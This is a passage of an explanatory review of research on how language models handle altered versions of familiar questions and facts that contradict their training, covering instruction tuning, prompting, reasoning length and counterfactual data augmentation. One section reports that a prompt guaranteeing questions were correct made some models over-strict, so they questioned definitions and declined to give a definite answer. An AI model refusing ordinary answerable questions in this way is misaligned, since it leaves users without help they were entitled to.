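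The models also favoured memory for some kinds of fact far more than others. On average they gave the remembered answer for 58% of official languages, 30% of capitals, 18% of book authors and 7% of company founders. Some of these differences arose because several small models could not name any of the books' authors even when given no false statement, so they had no remembered answer to fall back on.

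The evidence on frequency and size is correlational, but Fouilhé and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt directly. Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but favoured it 95% of the time when the prompt was an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A coherent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it.

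The swing suggests that a single prompt is weak evidence for calling a model stubborn or compliant. The test conditions were also unusual for models trained as assistants or reasoners. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text without its usual chat format, and in the tests where models wrote out an answer, they allowed only ten word fragments, which left reasoning models no room to reason.

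### How instruction tuning can weaken reliance on the context

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. Many of the examples include a document or table that the response should use. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this training at first makes models rely more on the context, as expected, but then partly reverses the effect.

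Researchers tested models throughout instruction tuning on prompts whose context contradicted stored knowledge. In Llama2-7B, the share of answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The same rise and fall appeared in two other models and with three tuning datasets.

One test resembles an altered riddle. The model must end the phrase "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", although the familiar ending is "fonder". Llama2-7B followed this instruction 40% of the time before tuning. Its rate peaked at 70% during tuning and then fell.

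Ordinary overfitting does not explain this well, because reliance on the context often began to fall long before the model had seen every training example once, while scores on standard tests were still improving. (Overfitting to a small set of fixed instructions is a separate problem.) Goyal and colleagues tested other possible causes by changing the training data. They removed examples that mentioned countries or capitals, in case the model was learning new facts that contradicted the test. They also tried keeping only the examples that used a context, about 30% of the dataset, in case there had been too few of them. Reliance on the context still fell in both cases.

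Removing the 25% of examples whose responses the model could best predict without the context nearly stopped the fall. Goyal and colleagues give a pair of examples that shows how these differ from examples that require the context. If the context states that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model needs it to answer what Emmy played, but if the same sentence is about Einstein, the model can answer from stored knowledge.

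Goyal and colleagues attribute the late decline to a change in which examples influence training most. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the response in each example, and examples with a high loss have the most influence. At the start, the Emmy examples have a high loss because the model has not yet learned to use the context, so training on them teaches it to do this. Once it has learned this, their loss drops. The Einstein examples then have more influence, and the model can reduce their loss further by using facts about Einstein that it had already learned. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer transformer, where the first training step shifts attention towards the context and the second shifts it back.

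Removing the redundant examples changed the outcome, which is causal evidence that they play a role. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to explain the change, since the earlier filter removed far more and did not help. The evidence for the mechanism in full-sized models is weaker. Attention to the context rose and fell during tuning as the theory predicts, but this is a correlation, and Goyal and colleagues say they make no causal claim from it. Removing the redundant examples also lowered scores on standard tests.

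*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few instructions in three tuning datasets depended on earlier context, which could teach a model to give less weight to what the user wrote. The rarity of such instructions probably contributes, but it can't be the only cause if models still come to rely less on context when every training example includes one.

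Later training also doesn't always have the same net effect. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after it and found that remembered answers became 13 points less common in Qwen3 but 21 points more common in the Instruct version of Ministral 3. They took no measurements during the training, so their figures neither confirm nor contradict the rise and fall. The figures suggest that the choice of training data matters more than whether a model is instruction-tuned.

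### Stubborn or compliant? The three-regimes proposal

Earlier studies of knowledge conflicts seem to contradict each other. In one from 2021, researchers replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time. In another, models read fluent passages written to support a false answer and accepted that answer about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, proposes that such studies measured different situations and that a different factor matters most in each.

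In the first regime, the model sees one document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most. A passage with a swapped name often still contains details about the original person, which would explain why models resisted it. In the second, the model's own answer is also an option, and what matters most is how well it has learned the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use, and that instruction matters most.

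Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. A single sentence stated a false answer. In the second regime, the model's own earlier answer appeared as a previous turn, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In a smaller test with 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and ignore the document. The table gives the percentage of responses that adopted the false answer.

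| Model | False sentence alone, well-known facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

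When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time. Nothing else changed, so the instruction is a cause of the difference. The earlier turn of conversation is also a cause, at least for GPT-5.5 and Claude. How well a model knows a fact is only a correlate, because Jeripity Venkata estimated it from Wikipedia page views and did not alter what any model had learned. The claim about document quality rests on comparing older studies, because the new experiments did not vary quality.

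There is also some doubt about what the second regime measures. The model's earlier answer is in the conversation, so the model can copy it without recalling anything. Jin and colleagues saw signs of such copying in GPT-2 XL, an old model. When the prompt stated both the true and the false capital, the model chose the true one 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying it from the prompt. The newer models might likewise be staying consistent with their earlier answers, though that alone would not explain why they stick to those answers more when the facts are well known.

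The idea behind the third regime comes from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), which tested models on the same conflicts in tasks that required different sources. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an implausible passage that did not, and 33.7% with a plausible one that did not. But when it was supposed to answer only from the passage, an implausible passage lowered its accuracy by about 31 points. Instructions evidently do not control which source a model uses as completely as they did in Jeripity Venkata's test, where the document was one short sentence.

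An altered riddle does not fit neatly into any of the three regimes, because it comes with no separate document and usually no instruction about which source to trust. The second regime is probably the closest match, since the riddle's wording triggers recall of the stored answer. If so, the best-known riddles should be the hardest to answer correctly once altered, which agrees with the correlation between recall and errors that Fascendini and colleagues found. To test this directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models, vary how many times the original riddle appears in each one's training text, and then give each model the altered version.

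## Do better prompts or longer reasoning help?

If a model repeats a familiar answer because the rest of the question outweighs the changed words, telling it to take those words seriously or letting it reason for longer may help. Neither requires retraining, so anyone with access to a chatbot can try them. Both work for some models on some variants. But a system prompt or reasoning setting applies to every question, including the originals, and some changes hurt performance on other questions more than they improve it on variants.

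### Telling the model to read carefully

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested a long prompt of this kind on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, three ants start at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. The chance of a collision is three quarters. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and never meet. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered three quarters, and one wrote that it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The wording is odd, so this may have been a sensible correction.

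The new prompt has the model read the problem twice, identify the question, list the given information, solve the problem step by step and check the answer. It also forbids outside knowledge, memorised solutions and assumptions about anything unstated, and lets the model reply that it cannot solve the problem because something is missing. The researchers compared it with a plain request to reason step by step.

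| Model | Plain prompt: variants right (%) | New prompt: variants right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 26.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7 | 56.4 |
| Phi 4 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 |

All five models improved by 4.7 to 10.1 points, or 7 to 15 more puzzles out of 149. Qwen, the best of them, still got 44% of the variants wrong. These are small, old models, though Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also mention gains of about 10% for commercial ones.

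It is hard to tell which part of the prompt helped. The researchers built it by watching models fail and adding a rule for each kind of failure, so it may suit these puzzles better than others. They say that the steps and the prohibitions worked better together than either did alone, but this doesn't show how much reading the problem twice helped. There is little evidence that restating the question helps by itself. Anthropic's old instruction to quote every premise did not help Claude Sonnet 4 with the surgeon question, but that is only one question.

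The ban on outside knowledge would also be a poor rule for a general chatbot, since people mostly consult one for what it knows.

### Promising that the question has no mistakes

A much shorter prompt tests whether models are correcting what they take for misprints. *Recitation over Reasoning* put a sentence before each of its 158 pairs of Chinese questions, guaranteeing that the question was correct and telling the model to follow its literal meaning. The average score on variants rose by about 5 points but remained about 47 points below the score on originals, which suggests that models were not only correcting apparent misprints. OpenAI's o1 gained the most, rising from 29.9% to 41.0%.

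This makes it unlikely that models fail only because they suspect misprints, but it doesn't rule that out, because a model can disbelieve the guarantee, as one did with the Tower of Hanoi label.

The same sentence lowered the average score on originals by 3.2 points. Most models' scores fell only slightly, but Gemini 2.0 Pro's fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and declined to give a definite answer.

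Whether the sentence improves overall accuracy depends on how common variants are. It raises the average model's score by 5.1 points on variants and lowers it by 3.2 on originals, so the overall score improves only if variants make up more than about 39% of the questions. The developer of an everyday chatbot would expect far fewer than that. The effect also depends on the model, since o1's score on originals stayed at 86%.

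### Showing the model an example

Another common suggestion is to have the model compare the question with the version it knows and list the differences. The closest test is again in *Recitation over Reasoning*, which placed the original question and its solution before the variant. This raised nine models' scores by an average of 5.2 points, or 12.5 points when the prompt also included a guarantee that the question was correct. With both additions, o1 reached 49.4%.

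This is easier than what the suggestion requires, because the researchers supplied the original question. A model working alone would have to recall the original accurately and treat it as different from the question it was asked. A user who can supply the original already knows that the question is a variant.

Examples of other variants don't require that knowledge, so a developer could include them in every prompt. One such example, with its solution, raised scores on variants by 3.8 points on average, and five raised them by 10.3. Their effect on originals would matter just as much, since a model that has just read five variants may well treat an original as if it had been changed too.

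The benefit again varied between models. Some variants have no solution, such as finding the odd ball with a faulty balance. GPT-4.5 answered 13.1% of these correctly without help, and 58.1% when the prompt included both the guarantee and an example of another unsolvable question. DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3.1% to 11.3% with the same help.

An older technique applies to documents that contradict what a model remembers. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed presenting the document as something a person said and then asking for that person's view. If Bob says that the capital of Poland is London, a model can report that Bob thinks so without claiming that it is true. The technique suits this kind of conflict but seems less useful for an altered riddle, because the riddle does not state a false fact and attributing it to Bob leaves the model with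 the same question to answer.

### Testing prompts on newer models

The most careful test of prompts on 2026 models uses a slightly different kind of question. In February 2026, a social media post asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The chatbots in the post all said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. The question leaves that requirement unstated and doesn't alter a famous text, but the failure is similar because a familiar pattern (it's close, so walk) outweighs the detail that settles the answer.

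An instruction that gets a model to answer this question correctly in a short test may stop working among the many others in a commercial system prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) began when InterviewMate, a job interview coaching system, answered "drive" while models without its prompt said "walk". Its prompt included STAR (situation, task, action, result), a scheme for structuring interview answers. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when STAR was its only instruction. When STAR was part of a long prompt written for a real product, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 attempts with one version of the prompt and in none of 20 with another.

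A single question cannot show that a prompt makes a model more attentive, though, because a prompt that made it always recommend driving would also score 100%. For *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right choice for both.

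They scored the models by selectivity:

selectivity = P(respects the requirement when it applies) − P(respects it when it does not).

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1, and a model that ignores the requirement scores 0, even if it always picks the cautious option. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement every time it applied, but also 18% of the time when it did not apply, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, but this score is inflated because their own judgements decided which pairs to keep.

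Li and colleagues then gave four models three general instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable improvement, a gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek-R1 was told to break the goal into steps. Listing conditions lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by about the same amount, apparently because the model inferred requirements that did not exist, but this drop was too small to rule out chance.

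A fourth prompt did much more damage. It told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek-R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 because it far more often followed requirements that did not apply. Its score on questions where the requirements did apply hardly changed, so a test using only those questions would not have shown the harm.

In an earlier test by the same researchers, the instruction to list conditions seemed to work well on a broader set of 500 questions, most of which were not closely matched pairs. GPT-5.4's score rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Llama 4 Scout's whole gain came from questions where the requirement did not apply. On questions where it did apply, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the model's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

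Other prompts might still help. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on the questions where the requirement applied. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to think step by step probably adds little, since it already does so.

Another of their experiments suggests why general instructions achieve so little. They varied the distance in the question from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking over driving. The preference for walking should fade with distance for a trip to a coffee shop, but distance should make no difference for the car wash, because the car has to be there. In every model, though, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount on a log-odds scale. The need to bring the car acted as just one more factor, much like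 the changed word in the argument about odds. GPT-OSS-120B answered the car-wash question correctly, but mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking in the first place. A prompt that makes a model more cautious could improve its score in the same way, without making it more responsive to the detail.

### When the user does not know which detail matters

Stating the requirement helps more reliably. Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" and compared it with an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's cover. The relevant clause raised accuracy more than the irrelevant one did, by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, and about 7 for GPT-5.4. Models that rarely missed the requirement gained little.

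However, users can add such a clause only if they already know that the requirement matters. A doctor who stresses that the parents have agreed to a transfusion will probably get a better answer than one who mentions it in passing. But the doctors who most need help haven't realised that the parents' agreement changes the case, so they have no reason to stress it.

A general instruction in the system prompt would reach that doctor, but general instructions have had weak or mixed results. A researcher can truthfully guarantee that a checked set of puzzles contains no mistakes, but a developer can't guarantee this about messages from the public, which often contain typing errors. A model that believed the guarantee would take those errors literally. An instruction to point out anything unusual and ask about it would avoid a false guarantee, though it would slow users down a little when the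 unusual detail was intended.

### Does a reasoning model notice more?

Comparisons between different models often favour those that reason at length. In the tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 alone solved 48 variants, while GPT-4o alone solved 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 10 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8. But o3 is newer than GPT-4o and differs from it in other ways, so these results don't show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning.

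In May 2025, Jang and colleagues came closer to a fair test by running several models with reasoning mode on and off. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 80 altered puzzles based on ten ideas and 84 altered maths problems. The maths problems come from AIME, an American competition for school students, and MATH500, a collection of competition problems. They asked for step-by-step working in both modes, so the test compares ordinary working with much longer working. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

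| Model | Altered puzzles, reasoning off | Altered puzzles, reasoning on | Altered AIME, reasoning off | Altered AIME, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 (off), R1 (on) | 54.0 | 50.6 | 45.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (off), QwQ-32B (on) | 30.2 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

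On the puzzles, reasoning lowered the scores of the two Qwen3 models by 27 to 30 points and Claude's by 20, but made no difference to Gemini's. QwQ-32B did better than Qwen2.5-32B, its counterpart without long reasoning.

The researchers also had a second model check whether the start of each solution showed that the first model had noticed the changed condition. The perception score is the share of attempts that pass this check. Their main measure, p-pass@1, is the accuracy among only those attempts.

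With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B passed the check on 96.3% of its attempts at the puzzles, up from 84.2% with reasoning off, but its accuracy on the attempts that passed fell from 74.3% to 38.3%. By this measure, reasoning made the model more likely to register the condition but much less likely to act on it. QwQ-32B's advantage over Qwen2.5-32B was also only in how often it passed the check (97.7% against 73.0%). When it passed, it was slightly less accurate (39.1% against 40.9%).

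The check is looser than its name suggests, because the judging model had to say whether any part of the working resembled any step of the correct solution. An attempt could therefore pass because of a step that the original and the variant share. Still, the plain accuracy figures in the table do not depend on the check, and they fall just as clearly for Qwen3.

### How the working goes wrong

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the errors. In "interpretation overload", a model tries several readings of a plain condition and switches between them, as seems to have happened with the infertile rabbits. In "input distrust", it treats the question as containing a typing or translation error. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more noticeable ones.

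They also measured when the original solution starts to appear. They split the working into paragraphs, used a separate model to turn each paragraph into numbers that reflect its meaning, and calculated whether it was closer to the original's solution or the variant's. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original's solution. Accuracy hardly changed until this ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the later parts of their working were more contaminated than the earlier ones.

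This fits the idea that a model starts on the right question and then drifts from it, but it does not show that longer reasoning causes the error. A model that has already settled on the wrong method will naturally write more about it.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Limiting the length of the reasoning is a better test of whether length itself affects accuracy. Jang and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write a fixed number of tokens (words or word fragments), then inserted a statement that time was short and the model had to answer. Separately, they tried three hints, based on the three error patterns, meant to assure the model that the problem had no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

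| Condition | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit or hint | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Low limit (2,000 tokens) | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Medium limit (AIME 6,000, MATH500 4,000) | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| High limit (AIME 10,000, MATH500 6,000) | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| Best hint | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |

The lowest limit on reasoning raised the score on altered AIME problems by 22 points, so for this model, continuing to reason must have turned many right answers into wrong ones. But the limit also lowered the score on the original problems by 44 points, so it would raise the overall score only if altered problems made up more than about two thirds of the questions.

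Original AIME problems take long calculations, while many of the variants are trivial. In one variant, a question about the outcome of six races becomes a question about a single race whose winner the text has already named. A short limit on reasoning works for variants like this but leaves too little room to solve the original problems. A developer would want the model to choose its own limit, but the model would have to recognise that the variant is easy, which it fails to do when it mistakes the variant for the original.

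The best hint raised the score on altered AIME problems by 13 points, to about the level the model reached with reasoning off, without lowering the score on the originals. Another hint raised the altered score by only 6 points and lowered the original score by 3, so the wording matters. The 13-point gain amounts to only four or five of the 34 altered AIME problems, and it is the best of three results. A similar gain on MATH500 makes it more believable, but the hint still needs testing on new problems and on more than one model.

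The maths problems are also less reliable than the puzzles. Three of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print are faulty, even though a small OpenAI model wrote the variants, another checked them and a person reviewed those that passed. One problem is to find every real number x for which (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) equals 2. The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. In another, the letters a to i stand for the digits 1 to 9, a to f must be six consecutive numbers, and the task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def) ÷ ghi. The key gives 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4) ÷ (7×8×9) is 6/504, or 1/84. The third is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers, but one of them can be anything above 1, so there is no smallest sum.

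A model that solved these problems correctly would lose marks, so the maths results may exaggerate the harm done by reasoning. A longer, more careful solution is more likely to disagree with a wrong answer key. The largest drops, however, were on the puzzles, which are simple enough for a reader to check.

### Longer reasoning about famous paradoxes

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in other models. They wrote 812 trivial counting questions that sound like famous paradoxes. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are (one).

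When Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate. The models typically began by naming the paradox, then tried to apply the mathematics associated with it. OpenAI's o3 did not show the same decline, but it did better when the researchers added irrelevant puzzles to the question. They suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise. Malek and colleagues' results with disguised puzzles are consistent with this explanation.

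They also let the models choose how much to write, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The longer answers from Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were again less accurate. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this, because the comparison is between answers to the same question, but a model might write more because it is already confused. The experiment with requested lengths is better evidence on whether writing more causes errors, although the models followed the requests only loosely.

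### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Both Malek and colleagues and Bedi and colleagues found that reasoning models generally did better on altered questions, but they compared different models, as did Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. When researchers test the same model with reasoning on and off, the benefit is much harder to find.

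The type of variant also matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 points lower on ReasoningTrap's puzzles with its reasoning mode on. On the variants in *Recitation over Reasoning*, its score barely changed, from 26.8% with reasoning off to 25.1% with it on. A likely explanation is that ReasoningTrap's puzzles become trivial once the model accepts a single condition, so its first plain reading is correct and further reasoning can only confirm or undo it. If a variant requires a new calculation, a model that answers quickly may get it wrong even if it has noticed the change, and longer reasoning gives it a chance to do the calculation.

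Models also differ on the same questions, as Qwen3 and Gemini did on the puzzles. On the altered MATH500 problems, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 26.5% at the low reasoning setting to 38.5% at the high one, while Qwen3-32B got worse with more reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't make every model less responsive to changed details.

Training may explain these differences. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined reasoning models trained on a mix of examples from DeepSeek-V3, which worked straight through to an answer, and examples from DeepSeek-R1, which backtracked to reconsider earlier steps. Making a trained model begin its reasoning with "Let" instead of "To" could change the reasoning's length, method and accuracy. The choice of method was related more to irrelevant words in the question than to the structure of the problem. Backtracking helped with arithmetic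 under unfamiliar rules, where the models did too little of it, and hurt on factual questions, where they did too much. If other reasoning models choose their methods in a similar way, a familiar opening could trigger the wrong kind of reasoning before the model reaches the changed detail.

The length of an answer is therefore a poor guide to its quality. In tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B solved far more of the variants than Llama 3.1, although its wrong answers averaged 51 steps and Llama's averaged 5.

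A clearer test would run the same model at several reasoning lengths on variants sorted by how much work the right answer requires. If the explanation above is correct, extra reasoning should hurt mainly on variants where a single condition determines the right answer. The test would also be worth running on current models, because the experiments that varied reasoning length used models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Qwen3. Fascendini and colleagues ran their newer models with extended reasoning off, and Li and colleagues left theirs on the default setting, so neither study shows whether more reasoning would have helped.

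## Does training on altered copies of familiar examples help?

Prompts and reasoning settings do not change a model's weights, so the unaltered details of a familiar question still bias the model towards the familiar answer as strongly as before. Counterfactual data augmentation is intended to remove this bias by adding altered copies of familiar examples, with different correct answers, to the training data.

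Models usually get better at handling the kinds of change they trained on. It is much less certain that they learn to notice changes in general, and some get worse at handling kinds of change that the training left out.

### How it works on a film review

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) applies the method to models that sort film reviews into positive and negative. One reviewer in the data describes "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gives the film 3 stars out of 10. An editor changes only the words that make the review negative, replacing "worst" with "wildest" and "3" with "8". The new copy gets the label "positive", and the model trains on both versions.

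The word "sports" now appears once in a negative review and once in a positive one. This matters because models pick up accidental associations. In this dataset, simple models treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Suppose that 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. The editors write positive versions of those 70 and negative versions of the other 30, keeping the word "horror" in each. The originals and the edited versions together make 200 reviews, of which 100 are negative, so the word no longer helps to predict the label.

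Kaushik and colleagues paid online workers 65 cents per review to edit about 2,500 reviews, and each edit took roughly five minutes. They told the workers to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, and their edits overlapped by only about 26% on average, so there is usually more than one way to reverse a review's label.

The researchers then compared models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited copies. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each model labelled correctly. The first model is a simple classifier that weighs individual words, the second is a small neural network, and BERT is an early transformer already trained on a large amount of other text.

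| Model | Trained on originals: original reviews | Trained on originals: edited reviews | Trained on both: original reviews | Trained on both: edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weighing classifier (SVM) | 85.1 | 54.3 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Small neural network (Bi-LSTM) | 80.4 | 59.6 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The simple classifier did little better than chance on edited reviews until it trained on some, and that training lowered its accuracy on original reviews only slightly. BERT had much less room to improve, perhaps because its earlier training had already weakened the accidental associations. When BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews, adding the 1,700 edited ones raised its score on edited reviews from 88.3% to 93.9%, while its score on originals stayed at 93.2%.

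A model might also learn to recognise edited text and treat it differently, without reading it more carefully. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. But this can't explain all of the improvement, because training on both originals and edited reviews also raised BERT's accuracy by about 4 to 5 points on unedited Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets.

### Words that matter but never change

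The same researchers also edited examples for natural language inference, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Later tests on this task were less encouraging.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 1,700 originals and about 6,600 edited copies. On examples from other kinds of writing, this model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. Edited copies repeat most of the original's wording, so the augmented set had only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set. Editing an example also takes about as long as writing a new one, so there is little reason to prefer edits.

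Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why the edits can even do harm. In one example, the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence, that the two children are eating something, follows from the first. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, which now contradicts the first. The editor could have changed "two" to "three" instead. Because "two" stays the same, it appears in both copies with opposite labels, just as "horror" did, and the model learns to ignore the number of children.

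So the method can't distinguish words that don't matter from words that matter but that no editor changed. Joshi and He proved that, for a simple linear model, editing only some of the relevant features can produce a worse model than editing none.

They then tested this on RoBERTa by sorting the edits into types, such as replacing a word, inserting words or changing a negation. A model trained on insertions got 79.3% of new insertions right, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But the model trained on insertions did worse on replaced words (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and on changed negations (55.0% compared with 69.3%).

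Training on narrow edits worked better with a second dataset, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit that the researchers tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, compared with half in the first experiment. The many ordinary examples may have kept the other relevant words informative, which would also fit BERT's result with 19,000 original film reviews.

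Accuracy on unfamiliar writing also rose when Joshi and He added more kinds of edit while keeping the number of training examples at 1,400. Simply collecting more edits did not have the same effect, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data worked better. This is probably because editors keep making the same few kinds of change.

The habits of the people who write the edits can also create new shortcuts. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and the edited data linked negation with contradiction even more strongly than the original data did. On a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to each example, accuracy was 49.6% after training with edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues found a similar drop.

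One response is to allow larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings training on these copies worked better than training on copies written by people. But freer rewrites make it less clear which words reversed the label.

### When a language model writes the edits

Language models now write most of these copies because they are much cheaper than human editors. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied two ways of doing this in *Truth or Twist?*. In one, the model picks out the key words in a text and uses them to write a version with the opposite label. In the other, it identifies the text's underlying features, finds the words that express them, and changes as few of those words as possible.

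Either method can produce a copy whose new label is wrong. A long, hostile review that loses only one harsh word is still hostile, but it is now labeled positive in the training data. Wang and colleagues asked 90 people to label samples of the copies. Depending on the model and method, only 42% to 73% of the edited film reviews had switched between positive and negative. The rates were 62% to 87% for news articles whose topic was supposed to change, and 100% for natural language inference.

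Having a model check the labels only partly solves the problem. In one test, Llama 3 70B judged that about 86% of its own edited film reviews had switched between positive and negative, while people judged that 42% had. The most reliable judges came from a different model family and had no extra training on the dataset, but even the best judge differed from people by an average of 23 points. Models trained on labels closer to the human ones also tended to perform better. Wrong labels, like the faulty answers in Jang and colleagues' maths problems, are probably more common in altered puzzles and medical cases, where the right answer is harder to check than the tone of a review.

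### Adding copies that keep the same answer

A developer can also include copies with irrelevant changes and the same answer, so that the model doesn't learn that every alteration changes the answer. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of copy. GPT-4o-mini wrote a copy of each text with the opposite label, and a program made another copy with the same label by blanking out words that had little effect on the label, such as "the". Training then moved the model's internal representation of each original closer to that of the copy with the same label and further from that of the copy with the opposite label.

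Their test on sexist language shows the effect of using only one kind of copy. People had rewritten sexist sentences to remove the sexism, and the model had to recognize that the new versions were not sexist. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Training data for RoBERTa | Original sentences | Rewritten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.7 | 49.2 |
| Plus random small word changes, same label | 91.7 | 37.7 |
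| Plus rewording by a language model, same label | 92.3 | 29.2 |
| Plus human edits, opposite label | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| SALAD, both kinds of copy | 93.1 | 88.5 |

Training on altered copies that kept the original label made the model less sensitive to changes that mattered, and its scores on the original sentences barely reflected this. Training a model on many rewordings of a riddle that all have the same answer risks the same effect.

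The ranking was different on film reviews. Random word changes averaged 91.5% across six test sets, slightly better than human edits at 90.7%, and SALAD averaged 93.1%. Four of those six sets contain reviews or tweets from other sources, where ignoring unfamiliar wording is more useful than noticing a small edit. SALAD differs from the other methods in several ways, so these scores don't show how much of its advantage comes from combining the two kinds of copy.

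### Premises that contradict what the model knows

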